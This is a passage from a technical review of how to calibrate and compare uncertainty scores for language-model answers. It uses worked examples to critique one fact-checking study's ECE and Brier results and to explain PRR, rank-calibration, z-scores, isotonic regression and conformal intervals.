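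The standard deviation appeared to be better calibrated at higher temperatures, with an ECE of 0.439 at a temperature of 0, 0.425 at 0.5 and 0.361 at 1. More samples also appeared to help, as the ECE fell from 0.428 with two ratings to 0.404 with five and 0.361 with ten. But the Brier score hardly changed with the number of samples (0.414, 0.425 and 0.421), and it was lowest at the middle temperature (0.420, 0.401 and 0.421). *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the variation between temperatures could come from the verdicts themselves. The ECE of SampleAvgDev varied less with temperature (0.168, 0.148 and 0.139).

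### Did the standard deviation run the wrong way?

Rivera and colleagues use the word "uncertainty" for a quantity that rises with certainty. When they asked GPT-4 for an "uncertainty score", they told it that "0 represents definitely uncertain and 100 represents definitely certain". Their formulas for ECE and the Brier score compare the uncertainty score directly with accuracy, which makes sense only if a high value means the model is probably right.

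SampleAvgDev, self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT also run in that direction, but the standard deviation and Deviation-Sum run in the opposite one. To use those two in the same formulas, a researcher would have to subtract their normalised values from 1. Rivera and colleagues describe the normalisation but don't mention this step for the standard deviation and Deviation-Sum, which ranked last.

PredClassMargin, the difference between the shares of the most and least common ratings, adds to the doubt. Rivera and colleagues write that a wider margin implies more uncertainty, but a wide margin means that one rating dominates, which is a sign of agreement.

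Failing to reverse the standard deviation would produce a large ECE almost automatically, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy, A, and the mean score, $\bar{c}$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \left|\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\right| = |A-\bar{c}|$$

The ECE can't be lower than the gap between accuracy and the mean score, whichever bins the researcher chooses and however well the scores rank the answers. Normalised standard deviations tend to be low because a few extreme values set the upper bound, and Rivera and colleagues attribute their poor results to scores "skewed to lower values". With an accuracy of 0.67, a mean score of 0.31 would guarantee an ECE of at least 0.36, and they reported 0.361.

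The Brier score fits as well. For a score that has no relation to correctness, it is

$$A(1-A) + (A-\bar{c})^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

If the scores have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.26 across statements, this comes to 0.22 + 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.42, which matches the reported 0.421. So a score with no information about errors could have produced these results.

A score that is informative but reversed would look even worse. Suppose the model is right on 67 of 100 statements, and the normalised standard deviation is 0.2 for 80 of them and 0.6 for the other 20. ECE uses one bin for each group. If the model is right on 60 of the 80 and 7 of the 20, a large spread is a sign that the answer is wrong. If it is right on 52 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, a large spread is a slight sign that the answer is right.

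| | AUROC | ECE, used as confidence | Brier score, used as confidence | ECE, after subtracting from 1 | Brier score, after subtracting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large spread warns of error | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Large spread is slightly reassuring | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Without the reversal, the useful score has the worse ECE and the worse Brier score. After the reversal it is clearly better on both.

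This is an inference from the published numbers, some of which support it better than others. If the standard deviation had been reversed and the resulting score had been too high in every bin, ECE could not have exceeded 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The reported values run from 0.361 to 0.439, which a reversed score could reach only by being far too low in some bins and too high in others. The trends also fit an unreversed score. Ratings agree more often at lower temperatures and with fewer samples, which would tend to push the mean normalised score towards zero and away from the accuracy.

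The hybrid is harder to explain this way. Its weight of 0.8 applies to the standard deviation, because Rivera and colleagues interpret a high weight as a small contribution from stated confidence. An ECE of 0.112 requires the mean hybrid score to be at least 0.67 − 0.112 = 0.56. Even if GPT-4 had always stated 100% confidence, the mean normalised standard deviation would have to be at least 0.45, which is high for scores that are skewed low. Reversing a mean of 0.31 gives 0.69, which would easily be high enough. Perhaps the hybrid used a reversed score and the stand-alone test did not, or the two experiments differed in some other way. I would rely more on the stand-alone results, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

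### A constant confidence of 0.5 does better

Assigning every verdict a confidence of 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, because the squared error is 0.25 whether the verdict is right or wrong. Every Brier score in the study is higher, and therefore worse. The lowest is 0.280, for SampleAvgDev at a temperature of 0.5. Someone who knew the model's overall accuracy, 0.67, could use it as the confidence for every verdict and get a Brier score of 0.22 and an ECE of zero.

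The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. Because the scores, as Rivera and colleagues scaled them, all did worse than a constant 0.5, none was usable as a probability. They could still have ranked the verdicts well. In the example above, the unreversed score with an AUROC of 0.64 also has a worse Brier score than the constant, but the same score does better than the constant after the reversal.

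The comparison also casts doubt on the best result in the study, the hybrid's ECE of 0.076. Among answers that share a score c and have accuracy p, the expected squared error is

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Averaged over all bins, the second term can't exceed 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22. The gaps between c and p average 0.076, and since no gap is larger than 1, their squares average at most 0.076. The Brier score should then be no higher than about 0.30, and much closer to 0.23 if the gaps are of similar size, but the reported figure is 0.334. The excess would have to come from differences between scores within the same bin, which are usually small with ten bins, or from a difference in how the two measures were computed.

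Agreement between repeated samples can be a better measure of confidence than a constant. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such agreement with stated confidence on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. Agreement had the worse ECE, at about 0.07, but the best Brier score, at 0.147, whereas always stating 28% would have scored 0.202. Stated confidence had a lower ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy, but this also meant that it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have meant choosing the less useful measure.

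### What would settle the question

The study is reasonable evidence that a min-max-normalised standard deviation should not serve directly as a confidence score. It can't show that the standard deviation fails to identify GPT-4's errors, or that SampleAvgDev identifies them better. Rivera and colleagues report AUROC only for how well the truth ratings separate true statements from false ones, not for how well any of the six scores separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

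Calculating AUROC for the six scores from the ratings already collected would test this directly. It would also show whether any score varied in the wrong direction.

SampleAvgDev might still perform better in such a test, partly because the study defines errors by splitting the six labels in the middle, which puts "half true" next to the boundary. GPT-4 could sensibly rate a half-true statement 45 and still get the class wrong. Such errors will be concentrated near 50, and SampleAvgDev measures closeness to 50. Ratings near 50 also have more room to vary, so the standard deviation may partly measure closeness to 50 too. A fair test would therefore compare statements with similar mean ratings and check whether those with more spread have more errors.

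The other option is to learn the relation between standard deviation and accuracy on one set of statements and test it on another. This would fix both the scale and the direction. The test should include the Brier score or AUROC, because such a correction can easily produce a low ECE. Lin and colleagues used histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of answers that had similar scores. It reduced the calibration error of every measure they tested to between 0.02 and 0.06, including one whose AUROC on the same questions was only 0.42. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* also found that a binned correction reduced ECE but made AUROC worse.

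There is some reason to expect sampled ratings to do better on a test like this. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* derived confidence from three measures of consistency between sampled answers. In tests with eleven models and nine sets of reasoning questions, this gave lower calibration error than existing methods that correct a model's confidence afterwards. However, truth ratings of political statements may behave differently from answers to reasoning questions.

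## How else can different uncertainty scores be compared?

The simplest comparison leaves each score in its own units and uses only the order it gives the answers, as AUROC does. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* ranked its 14 uncertainty scores against each other partly because a single method's scores can vary widely in range between datasets. Other methods rescale the scores without using labels, or use labelled answers to learn what each score means.

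### Discarding the most uncertain answers

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the remaining answers improve as a user discards the most uncertain ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share discarded and computes

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

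where each A is the area under one such curve. The oracle always discards the worst remaining answer. PRR is 1 if the score does as well as the oracle and 0 if it does no better than discarding answers at random.

Statements A to D from the earlier example have standard deviations of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and we assume the model is right about A and C. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining answers.

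| Answers kept | Discarding by standard deviation | Oracle | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Using the means as areas, PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes an older version of PRR that replaces each rejected answer with a correct one and plots the errors that remain. When every answer is either right or wrong, this version equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.50 here. Because the two versions differ, two papers can report different PRRs for the same scores and answers. PRR can be negative in either version. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) explains that a negative PRR means the score is higher for correct answers than for errors.

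PRR is more flexible than AUROC because it works with graded answer quality, such as 0.8 for a good translation with one slip. But it depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so a user can't work out from a PRR of 0.57 how likely the model is to be right about a statement whose ratings have a standard deviation of 6.

### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed another way to compare scores with different ranges. When they tested GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, semantic entropy sometimes exceeded 100, while two scores based on the similarity between answers always lay between 0 and 1. ECE can't be computed for a score of 100. AUROC can, but it requires marking every answer right or wrong. Huang and colleagues graded answers by their overlap with a reference text, so they needed a cutoff for "right", and the choice of cutoff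 changed the result. The negative log-probability of the answer looked worse than the other scores with a cutoff below 0.2 and better than all of them with a cutoff above 0.8.

Their method avoids the cutoff. Let r(u) be the average quality of answers whose uncertainty score is u. A score is rank-calibrated if r(u) always falls as u rises, so that

$$P(U \le u) = P(r(U) \ge r(u)) \quad \text{for every } u$$

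For example, if a score is lower than 90% of the others, the expected quality that goes with it should also be in the top 10%. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

$$\text{RCE} = E_U\Bigl[\bigl|P_{U'}(r(U') \ge r(U)) - P_{U'}(U' \le U)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

where U′ is the score of another answer drawn at random. To estimate it, Huang and colleagues sort the answers into equal-sized groups by uncertainty and compare each group with the others. Here is an example with four groups:

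| Group, from least to most uncertain | Average quality | Share of other groups with lower uncertainty | Share of other groups with higher quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The RCE is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 0.17.

RCE does not measure how far the quality falls. If the four groups had average qualities of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the RCE would be zero, although the uncertainty score would be almost useless. If each average is the share of correct answers in its group, and all answers in a group have the same uncertainty score, AUROC is 0.51 for this example and 0.76 for the score in the table. RCE is therefore best reported alongside a measure such as AUROC or PRR.

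RCE also depends heavily on the questions. For a Llama 2 chat model sampled at temperature 1, the average dissimilarity between answers had an RCE of 0.035 on open factual questions, and the negative log-probability had 0.211. The order was reversed on reading comprehension, with 0.179 for dissimilarity and 0.053 for negative log-probability.

Huang and colleagues prove that, if answers are either right or wrong, any rank-calibrated uncertainty score can be converted into a perfectly calibrated confidence score by a strictly decreasing function, but computing RCE doesn't identify that function. They also prove that a confidence score can have any combination of RCE and ECE values above 0 and up to 0.5, so in general you can't infer one error from the other.

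### Quantiles and z-scores

Quantile scaling and z-scores both put uncertainty scores on a common scale without labels. Quantile scaling replaces each score with the share of scores in the set that are no larger. A z-score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{u_i-\bar{u}}{s_u}$$

Here $s_u$ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty scores across questions. If the uncertainty score is itself a standard deviation, $s_u$ is a standard deviation of standard deviations.

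For statements A to E, with E as the outlier, the three methods give:

| Statement | Standard deviation | Min-max | Quantile | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.71 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.57 |
| C | 6 | 0.11 | 0.6 | −0.42 |
| D | 8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| E | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |

If E's standard deviation were 400 instead of 40, the quantiles would stay the same. The gap between A and D would shrink from 0.16 to 0.02 with min-max normalisation and from 0.42 to 0.04 with z-scores, so z-scores offer little protection against outliers in a set this small. They offer more in larger sets: adding one statement like E to 100 statements like A to D makes the range more than six times as wide but less than doubles the standard deviation that z-scores divide by.

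Quantile scaling resists outliers because it discards the distances between scores. For example, standard deviations of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 get the same quantiles as 5, 50 and 500. Quantile scaling also treats equal ranks in different sets as equal uncertainty, so the most uncertain of 100 easy questions gets the same score as the most uncertain of 100 hard ones.

Subtracting the quantile from 1 gives a confidence score, but without ties its mean is about 0.5 in any large set. If the model is right 80% of the time, the ECE must therefore be at least about 0.3. Ties can give low confidence to the most consistent answers. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, all five sampled answers agreed in 81% of cases. Those cases would all have a quantile of 0.81, and so a confidence of only 0.19.

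Z-scores keep the relative distances between scores, but they have no fixed limits and can't be read as probabilities. They are most useful when the mean and standard deviation describe the scores reasonably well, which may not be the case if there are a few extreme values.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, instead divide semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, which is its theoretical maximum when it is computed from answer counts. They subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score. Five answers that split three to two have an entropy of 0.67 and a maximum of 1.61, so their confidence is 1 − 0.67/1.61 = 0.58. The score depends on the number of samples, though. Ten answers that split six to four have the same entropy but a maximum of 2.30, so their confidence is 0.71.

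### Adding z-scores: SELFDOUBT

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, use z-scores to combine two signals from a single response by a reasoning model. One is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The other is the hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares expressions of doubt in the written reasoning, such as "maybe", with expressions of checking, such as "let me check":

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number of hedging expressions}}{\text{number of checking expressions}+1}$$

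A high ratio suggests that the model expressed doubts without resolving them. The combined score is the z-score of the stated confidence minus the z-score of the ratio, so a higher score means more confidence. Suppose the ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while stated confidence has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A response with a ratio of 2 and a stated confidence of 0.95 then scores 1 − 1 = 0. Without rescaling, the ratio would have 20 times as much influence as the stated confidence.

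Seven models answered three sets of multiple-choice questions. The combined score, SELFDOUBT, had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.751 for the ratio alone and 0.745 for stated confidence alone. Semantic entropy reached 0.741 and needed ten samples per question. A simpler score that combined stated confidence with the length of the reasoning reached 0.775, and the difference between it and SELFDOUBT was not statistically significant.

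These results used means and standard deviations from the test questions, which wouldn't be available for new questions, so Pandey and colleagues also tried a two-stage version. It accepts most responses that contain no hedging and scores the rest with means and standard deviations from 90 unlabelled responses per model. Its accuracy, plotted as more of the uncertain answers were discarded, gave an area under the curve of 0.894, compared with 0.899 for the original score. Accepting totals above zero in the second stage kept 71% of answers, of which 90% were right.

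Converting both signals to z-scores gives them the same variance, even if one is much less informative. On one set of questions, Qwen3 4B's ratio had an AUROC of 0.802 alone, but adding its stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.639, lowered this to 0.768. Labelled answers would show which signal should get more weight.

### Learning how accurate each score is

With labelled answers, a researcher can measure how often the model is right at each level of uncertainty and use that rate as the confidence. The labelled answers must be separate from those used to test the result.

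**Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bu)}}$$

where u is the uncertainty score. Kang and colleagues describe it as a widely used method. It has only two parameters, so it needs relatively few labels, but it assumes that the log-odds of being right change in a straight line with the score. With a = 2 and b = −0.1, a standard deviation of 0 gives a confidence of 0.88, one of 20 gives 0.50 and one of 40 gives 0.12. The fit also finds the direction. If b came out positive, larger spread would go with more accurate answers, which is the check missing from the fact-checking study.

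**Binning** groups the labelled answers by score and assigns each new answer the accuracy of the group its score falls in. It assumes no particular curve relating score to accuracy, but small groups give noisy estimates that can reverse the order of the scores.

**Isotonic regression** finds the curve that fits the labels best without ever rising as uncertainty increases. It merges neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order. Suppose there are six labelled answers:

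| Standard deviation | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Binning, in pairs | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer with a standard deviation of 2 is wrong and the one with 4 is right, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both a confidence of 0.5. The next answer is also right, so confidence would still rise from 0.5 to 1. Merging all three gives 2/3, and confidence no longer rises with the standard deviation. Binning gives answers with standard deviations of 4 and 7 more confidence than those with 1 and 2, probably by chance because there are so few answers. Both methods assign a confidence of zero to any new answer with a standard deviation of 15, but six answers are too few to justify that.

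Huang and colleagues point out that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can lower RCE, because monotone transformations don't change it. Strictly, this applies to isotonic regression only if it keeps distinct scores apart, and the ordinary version can merge them into ties. Binning can improve the order of the scores if the relation between uncertainty and quality isn't monotone. When Huang and colleagues applied binning to GPT-3.5's semantic entropy on trivia questions at a temperature of 1.5, the RCE fell from 0.104 to 0.028.

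### The LM-Polygraph comparison

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* compared four ways of turning uncertainty scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

- Linear scaling is min-max normalisation with bounds from a separate calibration set. It cuts off new scores that fall outside them.
- Quantile scaling is 1 minus the share of calibration scores that are no larger.
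- Binned calibration uses the average quality of calibration answers with similar scores.
- Isotonic calibration uses a variant of isotonic regression that draws sloping lines instead of flat steps, so that different scores get different confidences.

Two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, answered questions from four datasets (conversation, trivia, multiple-choice knowledge and school mathematics), translated French and German into English, and summarised news articles. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset's training data and fitted the four methods to the combined set. They then compared the methods on the combined test data.

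They measured calibration by the mean squared difference between the confidence and the quality of the output. They scored quality with AlignScore, in which another language model compares the output with a reference answer. This calibration measure resembles the Brier score but allows for partly correct outputs.

Binned and isotonic calibration did better than linear and quantile scaling for almost all the uncertainty scores. This is expected, because only binned and isotonic calibration used the quality of the outputs. Still, it is direct evidence that rescaling a score to between 0 and 1 is a poor substitute for learning how the score relates to output quality.

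The benchmark also measured how each method changed PRR. In this table, a positive number means that ranking improved:

| Uncertainty score | Linear | Quantile | Binned | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's check of its own answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.784 | +0.001 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.023 | 0.000 |
| Average dissimilarity in meaning | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.011 | −0.001 |
| Dissimilarity in wording | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.073 | 0.000 |
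| Number of distinct meanings | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.375 | 0.000 |

Linear scaling left the ranking essentially unchanged, as expected, but binning sometimes changed it greatly. The models' checks of their own answers were often worse than random at identifying poor outputs, so binning could improve the scores from these checks by reversing their order. Binning made the number of distinct meanings much less useful, perhaps because that score takes only a few whole-number values and binning merged some of them. The benchmark's recommended method is isotonic calibration, which improved calibration and almost always preserved the ranking.

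Learning the accuracy of each score matters less when the aim is only to combine several scores. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, averaged 19 scores after rescaling them with a calibration set of 100 examples. The table gives PRR:

| Model and questions | Best single score | Average of raw scores | Average of z-scores | Average after isotonic regression |
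|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Z-scores did as well as isotonic regression overall, although they don't use the labels. Both did much better than raw scores. On mathematics, neither average beat the best single score, but a user wouldn't know in advance which of the 19 scores would be best. A linear model that learned a weight for each score after isotonic regression matched or beat the best single score in all four cases.

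### Rescaling a standard deviation to match the errors

When answers are numbers, a standard deviation can keep its units and become an estimate of the size of the error. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, call a standard deviation calibrated if, among predictions with the same σ, the average squared error is σ². Their correction multiplies every standard deviation by a single factor c, chosen to make the errors on held-out data as probable as possible under a bell curve. If $e_i$ is the error on held-out question i and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation, the best factor satisfies

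$$c^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Suppose four held-out questions have standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 5 and errors of 3, 4, 12 and 10. The ratios of error to standard deviation are 3, 2, 3 and 2. The mean of their squares is c² = (9 + 4 + 9 + 4)/4 = 6.5, so the scaling factor c is about 2.55. A new question with a standard deviation of 3 would have an expected error of about 7.6. If the true answer were distributed like another sampled answer, c² would be close to 1 + 1/K, where K is the number of answers sampled per question.

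Levi and colleagues tested this on locating objects in photographs, where the single factor worked about as well as a more complex method. But a single factor can't correct the standard deviation when a language model repeats one wrong number, because the standard deviation is zero and stays zero when multiplied. The corrected value still implies no error, and the formula for c divides by zero if the held-out data includes such a question.

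Correct overall coverage can be misleading, because 90% intervals might contain the truth 80% of the time for questions with a small spread and 100% of the time for questions with a large one. Levi and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the predicted interval widths were random and unrelated to the errors, but coverage was still correct at every confidence level.

Levi and colleagues suggest grouping predictions by standard deviation and comparing the typical standard deviation in each group with the typical error. The expected normalised calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each gap divided by the group's typical standard deviation. If the standard deviation and error are 5 and 10 in one group and 20 and 20 in another, the relative gaps are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Like ECE, this measure can be zero for an uninformative score, such as one that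 gives every prediction the same standard deviation. They therefore also report how much the standard deviations vary.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction can correct intervals taken from quantiles of sampled answers as well as those a model states, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. For each held-out question with true value y and an interval from L to U, Epstein and colleagues compute

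$$d = \max(L-y,\; y-U)$$

The distance d is how far the truth lies outside the interval, and it is negative if the truth is inside. To get a coverage of 1 − α, the method sorts the n values of d, takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and widens new intervals by that amount at both ends.

Suppose nine held-out questions give the values −5, −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 15. For 80% coverage, the position is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. The eighth value is 6, so a new interval from 40 to 60 widens by 6 on each side and becomes 34 to 66. For 90% coverage, the position is 9 and the ninth value is 15, so the interval becomes 25 to 75. Nine questions aren't enough for 95% coverage, which would require a tenth value. At least 19 questions are needed for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

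The method works because, if the held-out and new questions are exchangeable, the new question's d is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. Assuming that the questions are exchangeable is much weaker than assuming that the truth is exchangeable with the model's answers. The method still works if the model is badly biased, but the intervals will be wider.

On rough estimation problems, with 500 questions for calibration, this correction improved the Winkler score by an average of 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals. The Winkler score penalises both wide intervals and misses, so lower is better. For GPT-4o mini at 99%, the corrected intervals scored 109, compared with 191 for intervals from token probabilities.

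Adding the same amount to every interval makes little use of the spread. An alternative is to divide each held-out error by the standard deviation of the answers, find the ratio q in the required position, and use the interval

$$\bar{y} \pm q\,s$$

for new questions. The width is then proportional to the standard deviation. But if the model repeats the same wrong number on more than 5% of questions, no finite q can give 95% coverage. Adding a small constant to every standard deviation avoids this.

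The coverage guarantee holds on average over questions, so intervals can still be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. Researchers can detect this only by checking coverage separately for different levels of spread or kinds of question.

### Labels and new kinds of question

Labels take work to collect, and a small number of them gives imprecise accuracy estimates. If the model's true accuracy in a bin is 70%, the standard error of the observed accuracy is about 10 percentage points with 20 answers and still nearly 5 with 100.

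The relation between spread and accuracy can also change, which is a larger problem. Consistent answers were right 90.5% of the time in Arana and colleagues' experiment, but only 52% of the time on Ding's graduate-level science questions. The models and definitions of consistency differ, but a user who applied the 90.5% figure to questions like Ding's would be far too confident in the answers.

Bakman and colleagues measured this kind of failure with thresholds. Using 500 labelled questions, they chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then checked what share these caught on 1,000 trivia questions. The table shows the average difference for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points:

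| Uncertainty score | Calibrated on the same trivia set | Calibrated on other factual questions | Calibrated on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average dissimilarity in meaning | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Model's check of its own answer | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

With a gap of 17 points, a threshold chosen to catch 60% of errors might catch only 43%. Semantic entropy was more stable, so two scores can rank answers equally well on the original questions but differ in how well their thresholds transfer to other questions.

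The problem is older than large language models. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, 2019) found that corrections learned after training were inadequate on a range of classification tasks when the data changed. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when the data changes, because the new questions are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones.

A correction can even make scores worse on data unlike the data used to fit it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction based on token probabilities that had a low ECE on the kind of data used to fit it. When it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. Another version, which used a learned predictor instead of token probabilities, transferred better across mathematics,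 question answering and changes of language.
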